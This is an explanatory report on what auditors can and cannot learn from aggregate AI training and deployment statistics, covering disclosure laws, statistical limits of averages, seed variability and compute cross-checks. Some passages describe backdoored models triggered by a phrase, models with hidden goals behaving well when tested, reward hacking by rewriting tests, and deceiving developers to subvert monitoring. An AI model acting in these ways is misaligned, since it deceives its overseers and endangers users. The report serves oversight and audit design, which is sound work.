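# What auditors can and cannot infer from aggregate training and deployment statistics

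## What are aggregate statistics, and which ones do developers disclose?

An aggregate statistic is a sum or average over many training steps, examples or uses. These statistics include the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model, the model's average error at the end of training, and the number of conversations that a company's safety filters flagged last month. Companies that build large AI models publish some of these figures and give others to regulators, but they keep the models, training data and logs private. An auditor, meaning an outside party that checks a developer's safety claims, may then have to judge a model without access to it. In the extreme case, called summary-only disclosure, the auditor sees aggregate statistics but no model, data, logs or checkpoints (saved copies of the model from particular moments in training).

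### From random weights to public use

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which regulates such models, defines a weight as a number that changes in training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

Before training, a model's weights are random, and so is its output. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeats one exercise trillions of times. It takes in a stretch of text, broken into tokens (words or fragments of words), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software measures the prediction's error against the token that did come next. It averages the error over a batch, which in a large run can hold tens of millions of tokens, and then adjusts the weights slightly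 in the direction that would have reduced the error. This adjustment, made once per batch, is called an update or gradient step.

The loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. If it gave three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.025, the losses are 0.11, 1.61 and 3.69, and their mean is 1.80. Some developers prefer to report perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss. Here it is about 6, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among six equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. When further training barely changes the loss, engineers say the run has converged.

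After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text but is not very good at following instructions, so developers train it further. Some of this later training uses examples of good answers or records of which answers people preferred. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. For example, the model might try to repair a program and be scored on how many automatic tests the repaired program passes. Developers then update the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did in one attempt, and a large RL run produces a great many transcripts.

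Training a model takes compute, the amount of calculation used, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest runs now need more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, treats cumulative training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability, which is why so much regulation starts from it. During the run, the developer also saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, partly so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. Investigators can also use checkpoints to examine the model as it was before further training changed it.

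Developers usually use a finished or nearly finished model inside the company before deploying it publicly, which means giving customers access through an app or a programming interface. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say this period of internal use lasts weeks or months. They give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The RAISE Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the company's own staff use has not been deployed under the Act.

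### An invented disclosure

No developer has to publish a page like the one below. Its figures are invented but plausible for a large model and consistent with one another.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion |
| Pretraining data | 50 trillion tokens |
| Batch size in pretraining | 50 million tokens |
| Pretraining updates | 1,000,000 |
| RL updates | 25,000 |
| Pretraining compute | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
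| RL compute | 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Total compute | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Training time | 100 days |
| Final pretraining loss | 1.80 (perplexity about 6) |
| Convergence | Loss fell by less than 0.1% over the last 50,000 updates |
| Conversations per month | 2 billion |
| Flagged incidents per month | 4,000 |

The parameter count and the batch size are not strictly aggregate statistics, because they describe the set-up rather than add up events. They belong on the page because the other figures are hard to interpret without them. For example, an auditor who knows the batch size can check that a million updates of 50 million tokens each match the reported total of 50 trillion tokens. If the product were 80 trillion, someone would have to explain whether the model saw part of the data twice or one of the figures was wrong.

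The rest of the page omits most of the detail behind its figures. A loss of 1.80 is an average over a huge number of separate predictions, some nearly perfect and some very poor. From the update count, an auditor can learn that the 400 billion weights went through a million successive changes, but not the direction of any change. The RL lines leave out which tasks the developer set and what earned a high score. The 4,000 incidents in 2 billion conversations amount to one in 500,000, but the page does not show whether the typical flagged request was mildly inappropriate or seriously dangerous. It also omits the rule the filter used to flag them.

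### What an auditor is looking for

Auditors examine statistics such as a model's loss to find out whether something has gone wrong that could hurt people. Different problems can arise at different stages of the model's development and use.

A developer might train a large model without declaring it, or declare a run of one size and continue well past it. Many legal duties begin at a compute threshold, so a company that wanted to avoid them would have a motive to do either. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, says that one of the things governments most want to rule out is a secret or unsafe frontier run in their own territory. Even an honestly declared run may produce a model with a dangerous capability that nobody predicted, such as a talent for finding exploitable flaws in software. Developers forecast capability from the inputs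 to a run, but Belfield considers these forecasts inexact, though useful, and says companies should therefore watch for surprises during training.

Another question is what the model learned. Poisoned data are training examples that someone planted to change the model's behaviour. The attacker could be an outsider who posts text where a developer's web crawler will collect it, or an employee with access to the dataset. One possible goal is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until a certain phrase appears in a request, and then insert a security hole.

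Other failures don't require an attacker. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, so a model could acquire a hidden goal, meaning an aim its developers never intended, while behaving well whenever it appears to be under test. A model can also reward hack, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests, and its score would rise just as it would have if the model had fixed the program.

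Once people are using the model, the concern becomes misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks, and whether the developer can detect it. Weak monitoring increases this risk and also makes misuse look rarer than it is, because a filter that misses nine out of ten dangerous conversations produces a short list of incidents. Internal use needs monitoring too, since a model used inside the company may have access to code and systems that customers can't reach.

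The laws cover only the most severe end of this list. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Most auditors would want to find a backdoor that slightly degraded the code of one government's ministries, even though its harm might fall far below the Act's threshold.

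### What European law requires

The European Union requires the most numbers. *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep, scaled to the model's size and risk. It includes the number of parameters, the number of data points, the computing power used, the training time and the energy consumed, which are all aggregate figures or close to it. The remaining items describe what the model is for, how the developer trained it and why, where the data came from, and how the developer cleaned and filtered them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also document their evaluations and results in detail and, where applicable, describe adversarial testing and the adaptations made to align the model.

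A code of practice specifies the paperwork for these duties. Signing it is optional, but a company that declines must show compliance another way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation group METR for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter and Meta among the companies that declined. The code's *Model Documentation Form* specifies which items go to the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, which go to national authorities, and which go to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. The same quantity can go to each recipient at a different precision. Filled in for the invented model, the numerical fields would look like this:

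| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.0 × 10¹¹ | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.0 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ | Nothing |
| Training time | 100 days, plus the days of use of each chip type | 3–6 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
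| Compute for a benchmark task in use | FLOP, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |

The AI Office can distinguish the invented model from one trained with twice the compute, but a national authority that reads "10²⁶" cannot. Neither holds the figures by default. The model's provider should give downstream providers their part of the form without being asked, but the authorities get theirs only after the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only what is strictly necessary for the task. Confidentiality rules apply to whatever the provider sends in response. The public gets a separate summary of the training content.

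The rest of the form consists of short written descriptions. The recommended length is 400 words for the description of the whole training process and 200 for the reasons behind the key design choices. The form's sample text covers random weights, next-word prediction and later training on human preferences in three sentences. The form has no field for loss, number of updates, convergence or incidents. A European regulator could therefore expect to see four of the thirteen lines in the invented disclosure.

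Incidents are reported separately. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must report each serious incident to the AI Office within a period that depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each report must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, which is far more detail than a count of incidents provides. The same code expects companies to engage independent evaluators for most new frontier models and give them adequate access, with at least twenty working days recommended before release. So Europe in principle allows outside scrutiny to go beyond summaries, although the AI Office's paperwork on the training run itself consists almost entirely of summaries. According to the guide, written in January 2026,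 the Commission would begin enforcing these provisions in August 2026.

### What California and New York require

California, by contrast, requires developers to publish far more, nearly all of it prose. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large". The transparency section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their models' weights, respond to incidents and manage internal use of their models. All covered developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must give a website, a way to contact the developer, the release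 date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and the restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

None of these items is an aggregate training statistic, and the section does not require developers to disclose total compute, token count or loss. Readers can infer from a frontier model's transparency report that the model crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, but the required disclosures reveal little else about the size of the run. Companies may publish more, and they sometimes include loss trends and measures of internal use. The law also lets them redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify these redactions, as far as those same concerns permit, and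 keep the unredacted text for five years.

Less is public about developers' internal use of their models. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. These summaries and reports of critical safety incidents go through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as a confidential channel. Incident reports are normally due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

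New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's rules. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The compute and revenue thresholds match California's, and the transparency report must cover nearly the same items. Developers will send their confidential reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Act also states that the compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so the invented model's total would be 1.5 × 10²⁶ instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

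SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report, from 1 January 2027, with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The RAISE Act requires the same of New York's new office from January 2028. Individual incident reports are exempt from both states' public-records laws, so outsiders can expect industry-wide totals that don't name companies.

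Those totals may well be very small. The RAISE Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The invented developer's 4,000 flagged incidents could all fall outside these four categories. The company could then accurately report zero critical incidents to New York and 4,000 flagged incidents on its website in the same month.

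| Regime | Aggregate figures | Descriptions and risk assessments | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Parameters, data points, training time, compute, energy | Training methods, data sources, evaluations, incident reports | AI Office and national authorities; a limited set for downstream providers |
| California SB 53 | None from developers; yearly incident information across companies, from 2027 | Safety framework, transparency report, risk summaries, incident reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use and incidents |
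| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yearly incident information across companies, from 2028 | Nearly the same as California | The public; Department of Financial Services for internal use and incidents |

The invented page therefore gives an auditor more numbers about a training run than any of these laws makes public, including several that no regulator can expect to find on a standard form. Commercial secrecy explains much of the gap. Belfield reviews what companies could share before a run begins and finds an objection to most of it. Compute figures indicate a company's costs and the likely performance of its next model, training dates reveal release dates, and a description of the data may help competitors or copyright lawyers. Belfield doesn't consider these objections decisive, and suggests weighing them item by item and sending the most sensitive details to governments instead of the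 public.

### Auditors on a deadline

What auditors can learn has become a more pressing question because the largest American developers are about to hire some. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. The plan had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those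 controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The commitments are voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a broadly approving piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a path towards self-regulation. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The full entry on the list is "Hire an external auditor", so a company could satisfy it with an auditor who reads internal transcripts all day or with one who receives a page of totals every quarter.

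States have only begun to regulate audits of AI developers. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, with rules on access and publication, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has passed two laws on who may call themselves an AI auditor, but Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

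Auditors don't agree on what they need. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. The article mentions model weights, internal evaluations, transcripts of adversarial tests and incident reports as things an auditor might ask for, and Anthropic's chief executive has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that no quantity of documents is enough and that auditors primarily need access to people. If Chiodo is right, aggregate statistics are a very poor substitute for an audit. But they are also the easiest thing for a developer to hand over and the least likely to expose a secret, so it is useful to know exactly how limited they are.

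If an auditor has only the invented page, and every figure on it is true, some of the problems described above might show up in the numbers, but others might not, however careful the analysis. The auditor's task is harder when there is reason to doubt the figures. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

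## Why can a safe and an unsafe model have the same summary figures?

Losses of 0.11, 1.61 and 3.69 on three tokens have a mean of 1.80. Three losses of 1.80 have the same mean, and so do losses of 0, 0 and 5.40. In the last case, the model was certain and right about the first two tokens but gave the correct third token a probability of less than 1 in 200. Someone who knows only the mean can rule out some combinations, such as three losses below 1, but can't tell which of the others occurred.

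An auditor with a page of summary figures has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The invented model has 400 billion weights and its disclosure has thirteen lines, so an enormous number of training runs would produce the same page. If the figures are true, the auditor can rule out every run that would have produced different ones. A true total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, rules out a run of 10²⁷. But if some of the remaining runs end in a safe model and others in a dangerous one, the auditor can't tell them apart by studying the page further. The auditor may still have good reasons to think a safe model more likely, such as knowledge of the company's security practices, but those reasons come from outside the page.

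### When a figure counts as evidence

A figure is evidence of a problem only if the problem changes how probable the figure is. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the figure if the problem exists divided by its probability if the problem doesn't. The auditor multiplies the initial odds that the problem exists by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a backdoor, or odds of 1 to 19. A figure that is four times as probable with a backdoor as without one raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. A figure that is a quarter as probable with a backdoor lowers the original 5% to about 1.3%. If backdoored and clean versions of the model would reach a loss of 1.80 equally often, seeing that loss leaves the chance at 5%, however good the loss is. So a normal-looking figure is evidence only against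 problems that would have made it look abnormal.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor's rule for raising an alarm has a true positive rate, the share of unsafe models it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of safe models it flags. The true positive rate divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio of an alarm. A rule that flags 60% of unsafe models and 6% of safe ones has a ratio of 10. But if safe and unsafe models produce the same figures equally often, the two rates are equal for every rule based on those figures. A rule that flags 5% of the safe models will then flag 5% of the unsafe ones, which is no better than flagging models at random.

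When the summary figures fit both a safe and an unsafe model, the auditor's starting presumption decides the outcome. If the auditor presumes compliance until the evidence refutes it, every company that submits only such figures will pass, and Cen and Alur point out that companies then have no incentive to disclose more. Presuming non-compliance would fail all of these companies, which gives a company with a safe model a reason to offer better evidence. Cen and Alur found that the rules for a New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring software call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify which hypothesis the auditor should presume. A significant result can only refute a presumption, so an auditor who correctly presumes that a system is fair could collect data forever without getting one.

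### How averages absorb failures

The simplest reason a problem can leave a summary figure unchanged is that it affects too small a share of the data. If something changes the loss by an amount *d* on only a fraction *f* of the tokens, the mean moves by *f* × *d*. If the loss rises by 3 on one token in a million, the model gives the correct token about a twentieth of its former probability in those places, but the mean rises by only 0.000003. The invented model's loss would go from 1.800000 to 1.800003, and a curve with three decimals would show 1.800 both times. In a dataset of 50 trillion tokens, though, one in a million is 50 million tokens, roughly the length of several hundred novels. To move the mean by 0.001, the same change would have to affect about one token in 3,000, or 17 billion tokens.

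Reporting the loss to more decimal places wouldn't help much. Losses on individual tokens vary widely, and if their standard deviation is about 2, the mean over a batch of 50 million tokens fluctuates by around 0.0003 by chance. That is a hundred times the shift the auditor is looking for. Averaging over more text would reduce the noise, but the auditor would also need to know that a clean run, which nobody trained, would have ended at 1.800000.

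Failures can also be concentrated. A coding assistant that writes insecure code in 1% of cases might fail at random, or it might fail every time a request involves one software library that comes up in 1% of requests. The published rate is 1% either way. A user who spots a random failure can ask again and will probably get secure code. But if the failures are concentrated, everyone who uses that library gets insecure code every time, and an attacker who discovers the pattern knows which programs to attack.

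Even a large random test may not distinguish these cases. An auditor who tried 10,000 different requests once each would find about 100 failures under either pattern. Repeating each request 100 times would distinguish them, because random failures would appear about once per request, while concentrated ones would appear 100 times on a few requests and never on the others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour the query's elicitation probability. The two assistants have the same average elicitation probability, but their maximums are 1% and 100%.

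When failures are rare, a safe and an unsafe model may both show zero failures in an audit. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent checks find no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean checks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, this allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the auditor would need 300 million clean checks to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

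Passing all 10,000 checks is strong evidence against a high failure rate but almost no evidence against a much lower one. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations would pass them all in only about one of 22,000 audits, so the auditor can practically exclude that rate. A model that fails once in a million conversations would pass 99% of the time. The auditor can hardly tell it from a model that never fails, even though it would fail about 100 times a day if it handled 100 million conversations daily.

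The rule of three also assumes that the checks resemble real use and detect any failure that occurs. If they detect only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm, as well as how many patients it studied and for how long.

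### The same training, different models

Different models could therefore have the same summary figures, and there is experimental evidence that developers produce such models in practice. Researchers call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. This is also called model multiplicity.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the growth in cases depends only on the difference between the rate at which infected people infect others and the rate at which they recover. An infection rate of 0.3 per day with a recovery rate of 0.1 gives the same early growth as 0.6 with 0.4, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, and more careful fitting can't distinguish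 them. In the standard equations, however, the epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population with the first pair and 58% with the second.

In the paper's main experiments, which used neural networks, the researchers trained fifty image classifiers with the same data and code. They changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, the classifiers scored 75.9%, give or take 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded images. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that accuracy on some of these tests varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard one. The researchers found similar patterns in medical systems. Models for diagnosing skin conditions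 had stable overall accuracy across seeds, but accuracy for particular skin types varied more. Models that detect eye disease varied more than expected when the images came from a new type of camera.

Cen and Alur point out that an auditor who holds the entire training dataset still can't conclusively describe the model's behaviour, because the same data can lead to models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The same is true of an auditor who knows the training procedure or the model's architecture. Only access to the trained model avoids this problem, so they argue that auditors need at least to be able to query it and see its answers. The dataset's length in tokens is also insufficient, since it contains far less information than the dataset itself.

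Language models show the effect too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on invented statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating angles between pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The spread persisted when the researchers matched the losses as closely as they could.

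Fifteen of Yang and Park's 278 models generalized well, meaning that they scored at least 0.30 on the mixed examples. The 27 models with the lowest loss included 2 of these 15 and 25 of the other 263, so a very low loss was about 1.4 times as probable for a good model as for a poor one. With so few models, this likelihood ratio is indistinguishable from no evidence. Yang and Park also tried a simple measurement of each model's internal representation of the cities, taken before the fine-tuning. The top tenth by this measure contained 7 of the 15 good models, for a likelihood ratio of about 6. The measurement was far from reliable, but it was much more informative than the loss. It also required access to the model.

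These models were tiny, their task was artificial, and they differed in skill rather than safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) comes closer to an auditor's concern. Researchers fine-tuned five copies of each of several language models with the same data and settings, again changing only the seed, and measured how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a billion-parameter model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Its parameter count, number of examples and number of updates would have been the same either way.

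Other evidence suggests that training is fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reports highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied some of the same models and found that runs of the larger ones made increasingly similar predictions as training went on. The largest model they studied had 410 million parameters. If the trend continues far beyond that size, seeds may matter less for the ordinary behaviour of today's models.

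The models ended up making similar predictions on common words, but Fehlauer and colleagues found that on rare words they agreed less at the end of training than at the start, even though their average loss had improved throughout. Dangerous behaviour is likely to involve unusual inputs, where this kind of disagreement is greatest. The seed experiments also probably understate an auditor's uncertainty, because they hold the data and the training method fixed. The same summary figures also fit runs with different data or different rewards, and possibly runs that an employee tampered with.

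### Would more figures settle it?

A longer list of summary figures separates a safe model from an unsafe one only if it includes a figure on which the two differ. Developers can argue that sensible auditors use several figures, and that a long enough list might exclude all the unsafe runs because each additional figure excludes some. However, two models can match on every listed figure and still differ on another. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines this as multiplicity, where the models match on each listed metric to within a set tolerance but differ by more than a tolerance on some other metric.

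Many lists of summary figures contain less evidence than their length suggests. An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios of figures that are independent of each other both when the problem exists and when it doesn't. Three such figures with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise the probability of a problem from 5% to 59%. If the three figures are versions of one measurement, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability rises only to 14%. Loss and perplexity, for example, are the same measurement on different scales, so publishing both gives the auditor no more evidence than publishing one.

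A second measurement can reverse the conclusion drawn from the first. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on a language model with 8 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model scored well below the original in harmfulness on one benchmark of harmful requests and above it on another. A company that published only the first result would give auditors the impression that fine-tuning had made the model safer. Auditors who saw both would at least know to ask what the benchmarks measure. D'Amour and Heller make a similar point about their image classifiers, for which a good result on one type of degraded image may be a poor guide to the result on another.

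Breaking a figure down by category helps when someone knows which categories matter. A dermatology developer who reports accuracy for each skin type shows variation that is lost in the overall average. Breakdowns also reduce dilution, but the categories may have to be very small before a change is visible. If the one-in-a-million tokens from the earlier example all belong to one category, and the developer reports the loss separately for 100 categories of equal size, the loss in the affected category shifts by 0.0003. That is a hundred times larger than the overall shift, but still too small to see with three decimals. With 10,000 equal categories the shift would be 0.03, which is visible if the auditor knows roughly what the category's loss should have been.

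Researchers with deeper access can sometimes discover the categories instead of guessing them. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose losses fell at similar times. The groups showed that the model learned different digit positions at different times. When they also divided each change in loss among different directions of movement in the model's weights, they found a further skill, carrying a digit to the next column. Neither skill was visible in the smooth average loss curve. The method needs a series of checkpoints and the loss on individual examples, and summary-only disclosure includes neither.

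A developer could also publish the worst results along with the average. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a test grow predictably with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing instructions for a poison, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In their method, it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast chance is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and nearly 2% for the worst of 100,000, although a test that tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

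In one study that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method needs only the ten highest scores, which a company could disclose without revealing the queries. A short list of extremes can therefore be far more informative than a mean. However, the forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as those in real use, and a few unusually high or low scores can make them inaccurate.

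A backdoor breaks that condition if its trigger never appears in the test. The model's riskiest ordinary queries may not reveal how it responds to the trigger, so the extremes can look the same with or without the backdoor. A developer also can't report a result for every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, more than twice the number of tokens in the invented model's training data.

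No test covers every case, but engineers can rely on a bridge under loads they never tried because well-understood physics connects those loads to the ones they did try. The seed experiments suggest that the connection between tested and untested inputs is much weaker for neural networks. A backdoor can be possible without being probable, and an auditor who has good reason to trust a company's staff and data may reasonably think the chance is small. But the published figures add nothing to that trust if the backdoor's trigger lies outside everything they measure, and an attacker who can read the list of measurements can choose such a trigger.

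## What do compute figures and update counts reveal?

Nine of the thirteen lines on the invented page describe the size of the training run, and most of them are related arithmetically, so a false figure may be inconsistent with the others. An auditor can estimate a run's compute in two ways, by counting the operations the model needed and by counting the chips that performed them, and check whether the estimates agree.

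### Two estimates of one number

To process a token, a model multiplies numbers by its weights and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much calculation again. The total is roughly six operations per weight per token:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

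Engineers often give the batch size in sequences, meaning separate stretches of text, so the token count is:

tokens = updates × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

For the invented model's 400 billion parameters and 5 × 10¹³ tokens, the compute formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the figure on the page. An update count means little without the batch size, because a developer who doubles the batch needs half as many updates to process the same data. The model's batch of 50 million tokens might be about 6,100 sequences of 8,192 tokens.

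The second estimate starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, gives 30% to 50% for large runs. The peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit ones.

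The invented page doesn't list chips, but suppose the developer adds that it used 44,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers. Their theoretical maximum over 100 days is 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the reported total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ implies a utilisation of about 40%, which is ordinary. If the developer had listed 15,000 chips, the reported total would exceed their theoretical maximum, so at least one figure would have to be wrong. With 200,000 chips, utilisation would be about 9%, and an auditor would want to know whether the developer ran the cluster badly or used most of the chips for something else, possibly training another model.

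For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates. But agreement between them is limited evidence, because a developer who invents one figure can invent the others to match. At least one number has to come from a source the developer doesn't control, such as a power meter.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the operation-count formula should include only the active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them, so its total parameter count can be far higher than its active count.

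### Checking DeepSeek-V3

A real example from December 2024 shows how far these checks can go. The Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. In most layers, a token goes to one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

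6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An auditor who used the total parameter count by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times the correct figure and would wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That is 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, implies a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per chip in BF16, a 16-bit format. The average was therefore about 35% of the peak, well within the usual range.

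DeepSeek actually did most of the heavy multiplication in an 8-bit format, FP8, which has double the peak speed. By that standard utilisation was only 17%, below the usual range. This isn't very suspicious, because DeepSeek kept several kinds of operation in higher precision and FP8 didn't speed those up. But the choice of peak makes a large difference to which false figures an auditor could catch:

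| Pretraining chip-hours | Implied FLOP per second per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.66 million (reported) | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 35% | 17% |
| 1.33 million (half) | 6.9 × 10¹⁴ | 69% | 35% |
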